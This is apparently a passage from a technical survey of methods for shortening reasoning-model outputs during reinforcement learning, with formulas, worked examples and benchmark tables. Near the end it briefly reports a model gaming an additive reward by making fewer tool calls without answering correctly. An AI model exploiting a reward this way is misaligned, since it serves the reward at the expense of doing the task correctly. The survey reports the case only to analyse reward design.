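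Two other models lost more accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, trained with a budget of 1,500 tokens, fell from 46.7% to 44.6% on average and from 30.0% to 24.2% on the AIME, while its responses shrank from 9,940 tokens to 2,914. Plain GRPO averaged 44.5% with 4,892 tokens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues do not give Qwen3-8B's score before training. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, *LACONIC* scored 52.2% on average against plain GRPO's 55.0%, and 30.4% against 37.5% on the AIME, using 46% fewer tokens.

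Tightening the budget on DeepScaleR-1.5B shows which goal gives way:

| Budget | Average pass@1 | AIME 2024 | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.28% | 34.79% | 2,462 |
| 1,750 | 49.11% | 31.21% | 2,410 |
| 1,500 | 48.33% | 29.58% | 2,119 |
| 1,000 | 47.05% | 28.12% | 1,643 |

In training, the mean length settled near the budget each time. It was higher on the tests, probably because the test problems are harder and the length limit is looser.

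The learned multiplier seems to work better than a fixed one. At a budget of 1,000, fixed coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 gave 46.8%, 45.6% and 41.5%, all below the learned multiplier's 47.1%, and only the largest coefficient gave shorter responses than the learned multiplier. Oddly, the 0.001 run lost 1.6 points against plain GRPO while shortening responses by only 3%, but single runs may vary by a point or more. The step size η mattered little, as runs at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 all finished between 47.6% and 48.3%.

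In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same method and also compare learned with constant multipliers. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, minus λ times the clipped cost, and they then clip the total to between −1 and 1. They describe this second clip as protection against extreme rewards, but it also gates the length penalty on correctness. A wrong answer starts at −1, so its length can't lower its reward further, and a correct answer can at worst tie with it.

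The constant runs keep λ at the value from which the learned runs start. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and target length | Before | Constant λ | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
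| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

The learned multiplier did better on both measures in the first two rows. With the tightest target, the two runs were almost identical, and both lost more than 5 points. Adjusting the multiplier can find a better penalty weight for a reasonable budget, but it can't prevent the losses caused by a tight one. Li, Ma and colleagues did not train a correctness-only control, so the small gain in the first row may come from training in general.

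### What the theorem guarantees

*LACONIC* updates the policy with the clipped cost but updates λ with the plain mean length, so the usual theory for Lagrangians does not apply directly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on what this mismatch can cost. Let R be accuracy and C the mean clipped cost. Let π\* be the most accurate policy that meets the budget, and let π′ and λ′ be the policy and multiplier on which training settles. Then

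R(π\*) − R(π′) ≤ λ′ × C(π\*) ≤ B/Lmax.

The first inequality follows because the final policy π′ maximizes R − λ′C, so it scores at least as high as π\* on that measure. Rearranging, and dropping a term whose removal preserves the inequality, gives the result.

The second takes the worst case for each factor. The multiplier is at most the ceiling, B/(Lmax − B). A policy that meets the budget has the highest clipped cost, (Lmax − B)/Lmax, when some responses have the maximum length and the rest are empty. The product of these two values is B/Lmax.

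With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 1, the worst cost is 0.5 and the bound is 0.5, or 50 points of accuracy. If the best policy within the budget were right half the time, the theorem would still hold if training ended with a policy that is never right. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call the bound conservative, and the first inequality can be far tighter. For example, with a final multiplier of 0.05 and a clipped cost of 0.1, the loss is at most half a point of accuracy. But a developer learns those values only after training, and may not learn C(π\*) even then.

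A longer maximum length improves the bound, which would be about 6 points at 32,000 tokens. But the ceiling on the multiplier would also fall, from 1 to 0.067. The proof assumes that some multiplier no higher than the ceiling brings the mean length within the budget, and a lower ceiling makes that harder to be sure of.

The proof also assumes that every policy update finds the exact optimum and that mean length changes smoothly with λ. The choice between 500 and 15,000 tokens violates the second assumption. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and the clipped cost, the best policy always takes the long approach when λ is below 0.046 and always takes the short one when λ is above that, so no value of λ makes the mixture that averages 2,000 tokens the only optimum.

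The theorem compares the trained policy with the best policy inside the budget, which is 63% accurate in that example. Even a tight bound would therefore leave out the loss that matters most to a developer who puts correctness first, which is the 27-point drop from 90% to 63% caused by the budget itself.

### PALU's accuracy floor

PALU gives each training problem its own length budget and tries to lower it while the model solves the problem at least 80% of the time. Its Lagrangian is

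L + λ(C − R),

where L is now the problem's budget, C is the floor and R is the pass rate under that budget. A gradual update of λ would need careful tuning and a long run, so Gao and colleagues replace it with a switch. If the pass rate is at or above the floor, the budget falls. Otherwise it returns at once to the maximum, 16,000 tokens.

The size of each cut depends on how much the correct responses differ in length. In the main experiment, it equals the longest length minus the median length among correct responses. Suppose seven of eight responses to a problem are correct, with 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens. The pass rate is 87.5%, so the budget falls by 10,000 − 6,000 = 4,000 tokens, from 16,000 to 12,000. If the model writes the same responses in the next round, the budget falls to 8,000. Generation then stops before the 10,000-token response is complete,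 so the pass rate drops to 75% and the budget goes back to 16,000.

GRPO trains the policy within these budgets on correctness alone, with no length penalty in the reward. A problem that the model solves less than 80% of the time keeps the full 16,000 tokens, so training on it is the same as plain GRPO with that limit. This approach comes much closer to putting correctness first than a token budget does. However, it protects accuracy only up to the 80% floor. On a problem that the model always solves, PALU will keep cutting the budget even if one response in eight starts to fail.

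Gao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on 12,000 mathematics problems:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.1% → 85.3% | 5,534 → 1,502 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.5% → 40.0% | 16,590 → 7,132 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.7% → 81.8% | 10,615 → 3,174 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.5% → 49.5% | 11,587 → 3,958 |
| Minerva | 26.0% → 24.2% | 7,076 → 1,922 |
| Average | 48.6% → 56.2% | 10,280 → 3,537 |

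These results are much better than *LACONIC*'s on the same starting model, but the two experiments differ in more than the constraint. PALU's run started with a 16,000-token limit, took 6,400 gradient updates and used about 1,100 hours of high-end GPU time. Gao and colleagues compare PALU with many length-control methods but not with plain GRPO under the same conditions. Much of the improvement may come from the underlying training, which PALU did not disrupt, and plain GRPO might have improved the model more.

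During training, accuracy on the AIME at first rose as responses got shorter. Later, accuracy and length both fell, so some of the last cuts lowered accuracy. Larger cuts shortened responses faster but slightly lowered accuracy on MATH500.

Setting a budget for each problem has a practical advantage when tasks differ. In a second experiment, with mathematics, logic and science questions, Gao and colleagues compared PALU with two methods that aim at a fixed 8,000 tokens. The 1.5B model's science answers already averaged about 6,500 tokens, so the fixed-target methods barely shortened them, but PALU still shortened them.

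### When normalisation changes the multiplier

A learned multiplier works only if changing it changes the update, and GRPO's normalisation can prevent this. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the cost term, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels the multiplier λ. Raising λ from 0.20 to 0.23 then has almost no effect on the advantages. *LACONIC* uses this normalisation.

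Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the problem more generally. If training adds the reward and the weighted costs and then normalises the sum, the weight that a signal actually receives is

multiplier × (standard deviation of that signal) / (standard deviation of the sum).

Suppose the main reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 in some group, a rule violation has one of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated:

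| Chosen weights (reward, constraint) | Weights after normalising the sum |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.87 and 0.49 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.42 and 0.91 |

In the second row, the constraint has less than half the reward's nominal weight but more than twice the reward's influence. The denominator also depends on every multiplier. Girgis and colleagues call this coupling and argue that changing one multiplier shifts the relative weights of all the other signals. Across a batch, the balance does shift, because the denominator varies between groups and changing one multiplier therefore changes how much each group counts. Within a single group, the division scales every signal by the same factor, so it can't change their relative weights, and the wrong ratio comes from the signals' different spreads.

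To fix this, Girgis and colleagues normalise each signal separately before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does with fixed weights. In the all-correct group, raising the multiplier from 0.20 to 0.23 then strengthens the push against long responses by 15%. They acknowledge that this method no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly.

A learned multiplier still needs separate normalisation. If the multiplier has too little influence, it rises until the constraint holds, so a constant error in the scale would only change the value at which it settles. But the error depends on how much the responses in each group differ, and this changes as the model learns. In a small grid world, an agent had to limit both contact with lava and low battery charge to 1% of the time. Normalising the sum drove both rates almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, and the agent gave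 up reward to be safer than required. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards the 1% limits and learning varied less over five runs.

The driving experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's route from images. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and keep to the right direction in 99% of cases. The table includes PPO with a Lagrangian for comparison:

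| | Before | Sum normalised | Normalised separately | PPO with a Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| In the drivable area | 78.9% | 88.7% | 92.8% | 89.1% |
| Progress score | 0.836 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.721 |
| Overall score, real scenes | 0.651 | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Overall score, synthetic scenes | 0.444 | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |

When training normalised the sum, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the car's progress kept increasing and it never met the limit. Separate normalisation made the model change its behaviour in response to the multiplier, but reduced progress. The model still missed the 99% targets for collisions and the drivable area on the test scenes, and PPO was clearly better at avoiding collisions. Multiplying the scores, so that any violation gave a reward of zero, scored 0.612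 on the real scenes, the worst result of these approaches and below the untrained model.

For mathematics, Girgis and colleagues made correctness a constraint and brevity the main reward. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K's grade-school problems and required a higher minimum accuracy from each larger model. The first column of results is for GDPO, which normalises each reward separately and uses fixed weights with no minimum accuracy.

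| Model | Floor | Separately | Sum | GDPO | PPO with a Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 71.2%, 293 tokens | 64.0%, 247 tokens | 62.9%, 297 tokens | 60.4%, 347 tokens |
| 3B | 90% | 80.2%, 350 tokens | 75.1%, 335 tokens | 77.0%, 330 tokens | 64.2%, 753 tokens |
| 7B | 95% | 88.7%, 257 tokens | 73.1%, 120 tokens | 76.8%, 127 tokens | 89.1%, 328 tokens |

The floor made the greatest difference on the 7B model, where GDPO halved the length and lost 12 points compared with the constrained version. But every model missed its floor on the test. Girgis and colleagues report that all of them met it in training and describe the difference as a small shift, but it is 22 points for the 7B model with the normalised sum. Training enforces the constraint only on the training problems, so a developer who needs 90% accuracy in use has to set the floor above 90% and check accuracy on separate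 problems. The comparison also lacks the models' scores before training and a run trained only on correctness, so it can't show whether the constraint preserved all the accuracy available.

### Delay and oscillation

The multiplier λ responds to past violations, so it lags behind the current response length. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) compare it with integral control in engineering, where a controller adds up past errors, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. λ keeps rising while responses are over the length budget, so it peaks just as their length reaches the budget. The length then falls well below the budget before λ has come down.

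A simple model continues the earlier example. Assume that λ = 0.20 would keep the mean length steady, and that each 0.01 above or below this shortens or lengthens the mean by 100 tokens per step. The second row gives λ after each update:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 2,600 | 2,300 | 1,850 | 1,475 | 1,363 | 1,569 | 1,991 | 2,417 | 2,635 |
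| λ | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.211 | 0.179 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Mean length with a proportional term | 2,600 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,850 | 2,000 | 2,075 | 2,075 | 2,038 |

Under the ordinary update, the length swings from 2,600 to 1,363 and back without settling. The last row applies Stooke and colleagues' remedy, which adds a term proportional to the current violation. At each step, this term, here 0.1 × (L̄/B − 1), is added to λ on top of the accumulated sum. The multiplier then responds immediately when the violation grows or shrinks, and the length settles near 2,000.

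Stooke and colleagues found such swings, or slow recovery from an overshoot, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. A larger step size reduced the swings but made λ jump between extremes, and the robots earned less reward. The proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of step sizes while keeping rewards high. Adding a term based on how fast the cost is rising prevented overshoot. These results come from robots trained with PPO, so the effects may differ in size for language models. In *LACONIC*, response length settled near its budget without such terms.

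A tight limit and a poor starting policy make the delay worse, because the sum of past violations grows quickly before the policy can react. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average, which can't exceed the largest violation. But the average fades to zero once the violations stop, so a policy that needs a positive multiplier to stay within the limit will settle slightly above the limit.

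The harm from a delay depends on which quantity is constrained. With a token budget, an overshoot keeps the multiplier high when responses are already short enough. *LACONIC*'s clipped cost helps because it is zero for responses within the budget. With an accuracy floor, the model stays below the floor for some time before training reacts. PALU reuses each problem's pass rate from the previous pass through the data, about 375 gradient updates earlier. Gao and colleagues argue that this errs on the safe side, since accuracy usually improves during training, which makes the old rate too low. On problems where accuracy is falling, the old rate is too high, and the budget falls once more before the reset.

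### Limits that the model cannot meet

If no policy meets the limit, the violation never ends and λ rises without bound. Roy and colleagues tested this by requiring their character never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew until learning became unstable and performance collapsed. When they rescaled the multipliers so that they and the main reward's weight always summed to 1, training stayed stable and recovered after they replaced the impossible requirement with a feasible one.

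*LACONIC*'s ceiling on λ has a similar purpose. Without it, a 2,000-token budget that the model cannot meet could push λ to 10, at which a correct 2,600-token response would earn −2 and a short wrong one 0. With it, λ stays at the ceiling and the model remains over budget under the strongest penalty the method allows. This is still bad for accuracy, because training then keeps an over-budget approach only if it improves accuracy a lot.

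An impossible accuracy floor is less dangerous for a developer who puts correctness first. If a model can't exceed 80% accuracy and the floor is 95%, the multiplier on correctness keeps growing until length no longer affects training. In PALU, the budgets stay at their maximum. The developer doesn't get shorter responses, but doesn't lose accuracy to shortening either.

Limits that are achievable one at a time can also be hard to meet together. Roy and colleagues trained a character under five constraints, and it learned to obey them all but never reached its goal. They solved this by adding a constraint that the character reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The equivalent in RLVR would be an accuracy floor alongside the token budget. Girgis and colleagues warn that one infeasible constraint can stop progress on the others, so a developer who sets both limits still has to decide which to prioritize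 if the model can't meet both. Capping only the token multiplier would give priority to the accuracy floor.

### Averages and single prompts

An average budget lets a model use more tokens on hard problems if it uses fewer on easy ones. With a budget of 2,000, half the responses could take 500 tokens and the other half 3,500. Liu, Zhao and colleagues give this flexibility as their reason for limiting the average, but the reward in *LACONIC* discourages it. Whenever λ is above zero, the reward penalizes each 3,500-token response for the 1,500 tokens over 2,000, even if the batch average is within the budget.

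Their results show little sign of the intended shift. With DeepScaleR-1.5B, responses became 48% shorter on MATH and 51% shorter on the much harder AIME, while scores fell by 0.3 points on MATH and 4 points on AIME. Liu, Zhao and colleagues list the single average budget among the method's limitations.

An average accuracy floor has the same weakness, because a model can meet 80% overall by solving every easy problem and 60% of the hard ones. Limits for each prompt prevent this but estimate accuracy from only a few samples. With eight responses, PALU's 80% floor requires seven correct answers. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time misses the floor in 19% of rounds and unnecessarily gets its full budget back. One that it solves only 60% of the time meets the floor in 11% of rounds, and PALU then cuts its budget. More samples per prompt would reduce both errors but require more training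 compute.

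## Varying the penalty with difficulty and over training

A learned multiplier adjusts the penalty to meet a limit, but developers can also write the adjustment rule themselves, tying the penalty to a problem's difficulty, the model's current accuracy or the stage of training. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* argues for using several of these factors at once, because the model's behaviour changes during training and easy questions need less reasoning than hard ones.

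### Penalties that grow with the solve rate

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, charge more per token on problems that the model usually solves. Their reward is

reward = correctness − β × length × max(p, 1/K),

where p is the share of the K sampled responses that are correct. With β at 10⁻⁷, a 10,000-token response costs 0.001 on a problem that the model always solves and 0.0001 on one that it solves 10% of the time. Wrong answers pay too, and the 1/K term keeps the penalty above zero even when every answer is wrong.

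These penalties are tiny, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation determines where they matter. If half the group is correct, a difference of 10,000 tokens changes an advantage by 0.001. If the whole group is correct, the division cancels both β and p, so length has its full effect. Most of the pressure to shorten responses therefore comes from problems that the model solves every time, and little comes from the formula's gradual increase in the penalty.

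All-wrong groups can also add pressure, but the small constant ε in the denominator weakens it. If lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, K is 16 and ε is 0.0001, the length signal has 67% of its full strength in an all-correct group and 11% in an all-wrong one.

The table gives accuracy and mean tokens for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response in the tests:

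| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, before | 81%, 2,326 | 22%, 3,906 | 47%, 3,309 |
| DeepScaleR, β = 10⁻⁷ | 80%, 646 | 24%, 2,254 | 51%, 2,107 |
| DeepSeek-R1, before | 72%, 2,804 | 12%, 4,007 | 36%, 3,606 |
| DeepSeek-R1, β = 10⁻⁷ | 79%, 679 | 25%, 2,740 | 51%, 1,631 |
| DeepSeek-R1, β = 10⁻⁸ | 78%, 1,063 | 21%, 2,993 | 49%, 2,070 |

Cutting β to a tenth still left MATH-500 responses 62% shorter than before training, as one would expect if β largely cancels.

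The test limit makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. DeepScaleR averaged 3,906 tokens on the AIME before training, so most of its responses must have hit the limit, many before reaching an answer. In *LACONIC*'s tests, which allowed 32,000 tokens, DeepScaleR scored 38.75% on the 2024 problems. The table therefore shows that the trained models do better under a tight limit, but not that they kept the accuracy they had before training when given enough tokens.

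Xiang and colleagues also compared response lengths on the hardest 30% and easiest 30% of problems. Responses to the hardest problems were 2.41 times as long for the original DeepScaleR and 5.35 times as long after training. The ratio was 4.57 for a public model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies to correct answers and ignores the solve rate. The two trained models had different training, so the solve-rate term may explain little of the gap between 4.57 and 5.35.

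*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses response length as the sign of difficulty. In its main setting, a correct answer of length L receives a reward of 1 + α/√L, and a wrong one receives 0. With α at 4, a correct 300-token answer gets 0.07 more than a correct 600-token one, but a correct 7,000-token answer gets only 0.008 more than a correct 10,000-token one. The curve flattens with length, as Composer 2's penalty does. The optimiser, RLOO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the smaller difference stays small.

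They trained on 3,200 grade-school problems from GSM8K, with a 2,000-token limit, and averaged three runs. For the 7B model:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 92.4%, 4,141 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 89.2%, 226 | 90.7%, 2,329 | 48.7%, 9,721 |
| Ling and colleagues' reward | 90.1%, 218 | 91.3%, 1,906 | 55.7%, 9,056 |

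The 1.5B model became more accurate on all three benchmarks, but no comparison run used only the correctness reward, so the gain could come from the extra training.

### Switching the penalty off when accuracy drops

A solve-rate rule looks at one problem at a time. Short-RL, which Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, introduce, looks at the whole batch. The length reward is active only while

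batch accuracy ≥ best batch accuracy so far − τ,

where τ is a tolerance. When it is active, a correct answer of length L gets an extra

0.5 − (L − Lmin)/(Lmax − Lmin),

where Lmin and Lmax are the shortest and longest correct lengths for that problem. Answers within a set distance of the shortest, such as 200 tokens, get the full 0.5. Wrong answers get nothing extra.

Yuan and colleagues first tried Kimi k1.5's length reward from the start of training on logic puzzles, with weights from 1 down to 0.01. Responses quickly became very short and accuracy fell. Restricting the reward to correct answers and exempting those near the shortest length helped, but accuracy was still unstable in some settings, so they added the accuracy trigger. With all three changes, responses on logic puzzles were 40% shorter and performance rose 14%, while responses on mathematics were 33% shorter and performance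 was preserved. These reductions are averages over the training steps, not measurements of the final model's responses.

The trigger is cautious because the best batch accuracy so far is partly luck. Suppose true accuracy stays at 60% and batches vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. After 100 batches, the best will be about 67.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, only about one batch in five qualifies for the length reward, even though the model has not gotten worse.

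Other methods trigger the length penalty differently. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) sets the reward to correctness − α × excess length, where α is zero when a group's accuracy is below a threshold and grows with accuracy above it. *AALC* (2025) compares accuracy on a validation set with a target that changes during training, and phases in the length reward smoothly. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards short correct answers only on problems above an accuracy threshold. It then picks the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy on 200 validation problems. That is a difference of only two problems, so chance can easily affect the choice.

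### Alternating budgeted and unbudgeted phases

A model that trains under a tight budget may stop benefiting from extra tokens when it has them. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, calls this "length-overfitting". Its remedy, Toggle, switches between two rewards every m training iterations:

- In the budgeted phase, a correct answer earns 1 if it is within the problem's budget or if the group's accuracy is below a threshold λ. Otherwise it earns 0.
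- In the unbudgeted phase, every correct answer earns 1.

The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers to that problem. Kimi Team estimates it once, at the start of training, so unlike *HMPO*'s median, it does not keep falling as responses get shorter.

Suppose six of eight answers are correct, two of them within the budget, and λ is below 75%. Kimi Team's optimiser subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If the model wrote the same answers in both phases, the advantages would be:

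| Answer | Budgeted phase | Unbudgeted phase | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within budget | +0.75 | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| Correct, over budget | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

In the budgeted phase, training penalizes a correct answer that is over the budget as much as a wrong one. In this example, the unbudgeted phase exactly offsets that penalty. It can't do so on a problem that the model always solves, because every advantage in the unbudgeted phase is then zero. If four of eight correct answers are over the budget, each of those four has an advantage of −0.5 in the budgeted phase and 0 in the unbudgeted phase, so its total is −0.5.

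Toggle shortened the output of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, by 25% to 30% on average with a "negligible" effect on performance. After training on mathematics and programming alone, the model also wrote less on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two tests of wider knowledge, with a marginal loss of accuracy. This before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of alternating from that of the accuracy threshold. Training a model with the budget always on, then testing it with a generous token limit, would show whether alternating prevents length-overfitting.

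### Tightening the limit

Instead of alternating, a developer can start with a loose token limit and lower it during training. ThinkPrune, a 2025 method, trains in three stages with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it performed reasonably well with a 4,096-token limit but poorly at 2,048 and below.

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, let the model's success set the pace. For each problem, they choose the smallest budget, no lower than the final target, that satisfies

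share correct within the budget ≥ min(β, share correct with no budget),

where β is now a success threshold. Suppose eight of ten answers are correct, with 500, 800, 1,000, 1,200, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. With β at 50% and a low final target, the budget is 2,000 tokens, because five answers in ten are correct and fit within it. The three longer correct answers earn nothing. If only three answers were correct, the budget would be the length of the longest, and all three would keep their reward. The rule therefore spares problems that the model seldom solves, but lets accuracy fall towards β on the others.

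Over 400,000 training episodes, their model's reasoning on one unseen question about a discounted bill shrank from a short paragraph to the single line "100*.7=70". They also analyse a simple task shaped like a binary tree, where gradually tightening the budget leads to faster learning than imposing the final budget at once.

*ExpThink* (2026) sets each problem's target length from the shortest correct answer found so far, so one lucky guess can make the target too low. The results depend heavily on the reward for correct answers longer than the target. When this reward was 0, the same as for a wrong answer, the model learned to write very short and mostly wrong responses. Raising it to 0.3 only partly restored accuracy. At 0.7, accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than with the default on most benchmarks, but responses were over 50% longer.

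Truncation limits can also vary between problems. Liu and colleagues extend *DLER* by lowering the limit for easy questions and relaxing it for hard ones. This shortened responses by a further 15% on the 1.5B model and 11% on the 7B model.

### Effort settings

All these rules fix the balance between accuracy and length during training. An effort setting leaves part of that choice to the user, who states how much reasoning the model should do. L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), puts a token budget in the prompt. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists its reward as correctness minus a charge for missing the budget:

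reward = correctness − α × |length − requested length|.

If α is 1 per 10,000 tokens and the requested length is 1,000 tokens, a correct 3,000-token answer earns 0.8 and a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens earns 0. Every correct answer earns more than every wrong one as long as α times the largest possible deviation from the requested length is below 1. But the reward also penalises correct answers that are shorter than requested, so it encourages padding on easy problems.

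Xiang and colleagues' measurements fit this. The version of L1 that aims for an exact length wrote 2,900 to 3,000 tokens regardless of difficulty, and its ratio of tokens on hard problems to tokens on easy ones was 1.01. A version that treats the requested length as a maximum had a ratio of 1.36, but on some datasets it used fewer tokens on the hardest problems than on easier ones. This second version was competitive on OlympiadBench and the AIME, but the user has to guess the right budget before seeing how hard the problem is.

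Developers still need to protect correctness when they train a model with an effort setting. A user who asks for a brief answer may accept some loss of accuracy, but one who chooses the highest setting presumably does not. Developers should therefore compare the model's accuracy at the highest setting with that of a model trained on correctness alone.

### Whether to press on easy problems

Solve-rate rules put the most pressure on problems that the model always solves. Rules that keep every correct answer's advantage at or above zero, such as *SmartThinker*'s bound, remove the pressure from the same problems. The table compares them for a group in which the longest correct answer has a cost of 1 and correct answers cost 0.5 on average:

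| Share correct | Xiang and colleagues' factor | Accuracy threshold of 80% | *SmartThinker*'s coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | Off | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.5 | Off | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.9 | On | 0.18 |
| 100% | 1 | On | 0 |

Penalizing length more heavily on easy problems saves tokens where they are least likely to affect the answer, and preserves the long reasoning that hard problems need. Keeping advantages non-negative for valid long solutions to easy problems means that training doesn't discourage steps the model may need on harder ones.

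The evidence supports each side in part. Ling and colleagues' 7B model was trained only on easy problems and kept its accuracy on the AIME, so pressure on easy problems need not reduce accuracy on hard ones, though the model did lose 2.5 points on the easy problems. Arora and Zanette's penalty, applied to the same training problems, lowered AIME accuracy by 6 points, so the form of the penalty seems to matter too. On the other side, *SmartThinker* and GR³ shortened responses to MATH500 by half or more without any direct pressure on all-correct groups, which suggests that this pressure may be unnecessary.

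A direct test would train the same model to the same average length in two ways. One set of runs would penalise length only in all-correct groups, and the other only in mixed groups, with no negative advantages for correct answers. The test would then measure which method hurts accuracy less on easy problems, hard problems and types of problem not seen in training, using a generous token limit.

### When short tasks dominate training

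Kinds of problem absent from training matter because a model can carry a habit of brevity over to them. Before training the reasoning specialist whose scores rose and then fell, Vollmer put the larger Metis-1.6 model through a general stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded brevity. The table gives scores and median tokens when the model reasons before answering:

| Benchmark | Before | Step 198 | Step 264 |
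|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.02%, 13,857 | 43.43%, 2,687 | 35.86%, 978 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 60.00%, 23,400 | 40.00%, 3,713 | 33.33%, 2,224 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.07%, 1,197 | 84.48%, 243 | 80.84%, 119 |
| BFCL v4 (tool calls) | 58.60%, 260 | 53.00%, 84 | 51.00%, 63 |

Vollmer blames the mixture of tasks. Function calls, instruction constraints and data formatting made up 75.3% of the prompts, and a checklist of 150 to 400 tokens is enough for them. Mathematics made up the other 24.7%. The mixture included no science problems because he had reserved them for the specialist. In his account, the model learned to answer graduate-level science with a checklist too. When it answered without reasoning first, its GPQA Diamond score rose slightly by step 198, from 32.83% to 35.35%, so it had probably not lost the knowledge.

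A trigger based on batch accuracy would probably have missed the problem. If the IFEval and AIME scores approximate accuracy on the two kinds of prompt, average accuracy rises from 68% to 73% by step 198 while mathematics accuracy falls by 20 points. A rule applied to each problem could have reduced the penalty on mathematics, but it could not have detected a decline in science because there were no science problems in training.

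The response limit could also explain this result, in whole or in part. It fell from 49,152 to 20,480 tokens during this stage, below the median length of the original model's AIME responses, and two of every three rounds used an even shorter limit. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) suggests that training under a short limit can make a model produce shorter outputs regardless of the length reward.

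The task mixture may also have made the limit fall too easily. Vollmer lowered it by 4,096 tokens whenever truncation affected less than 1% of all correct responses, and less than 2% of correct responses to hard prompts, in two consecutive sets of samples. Responses to short tasks almost never reach the limit, so including them lowers the overall share affected. If all kinds of prompt had equal solve rates, truncation could affect 4% of correct mathematics responses before the overall share reached 1%.

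The next stage offers some evidence for Vollmer's explanation. The specialist inherited the lower limit and trained on mathematics and science. It regained 8 points on GPQA Diamond in 40 steps, although its responses grew only slightly. But it was still 8 points below the original model, and its AIME score did not recover, so the mixture explains the decline in science better than the decline in mathematics.

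For the next version, Vollmer plans a shorter stage with 30% mathematics, 20% science, 15% code, 15% instruction following, 10% tool calls and 10% knowledge questions. To separate the two causes, he would need to train on both the old and new mixtures, using a fixed limit and a falling limit for each.

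## Safety rules and tool use as secondary signals

Penalizing length carries fairly little risk, because a shorter correct answer is nearly always acceptable. Secondary signals for tool use and safety are riskier. A model that skips a search may miss the fact it needed to answer correctly, and one that breaks a safety rule may do more harm than a wrong answer would.

### Charging for tool calls

A tool call's output stays in the text the model processes at every later turn, so one useless call adds computation to all the remaining turns. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a judge model examine 221 attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of long research tasks. The judge classified 68% of the calls as removable.

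Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, multiply correctness by a score for using few calls. Let m be the number of calls in an attempt and n the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question so far. If n is at least 1, their formula simplifies to

tool score = sin(πm/(m + n)).

If n is 0, the score is cos(πm/(2m + c)), where c is the maximum number of calls, 4 in their search experiments. A correct answer then earns:

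| Fewest calls so far | 0 calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Wrong answers earn 0. When Wang and colleagues instead added the correctness and tool-use signals together, the model raised its reward by making fewer tool calls without answering correctly.

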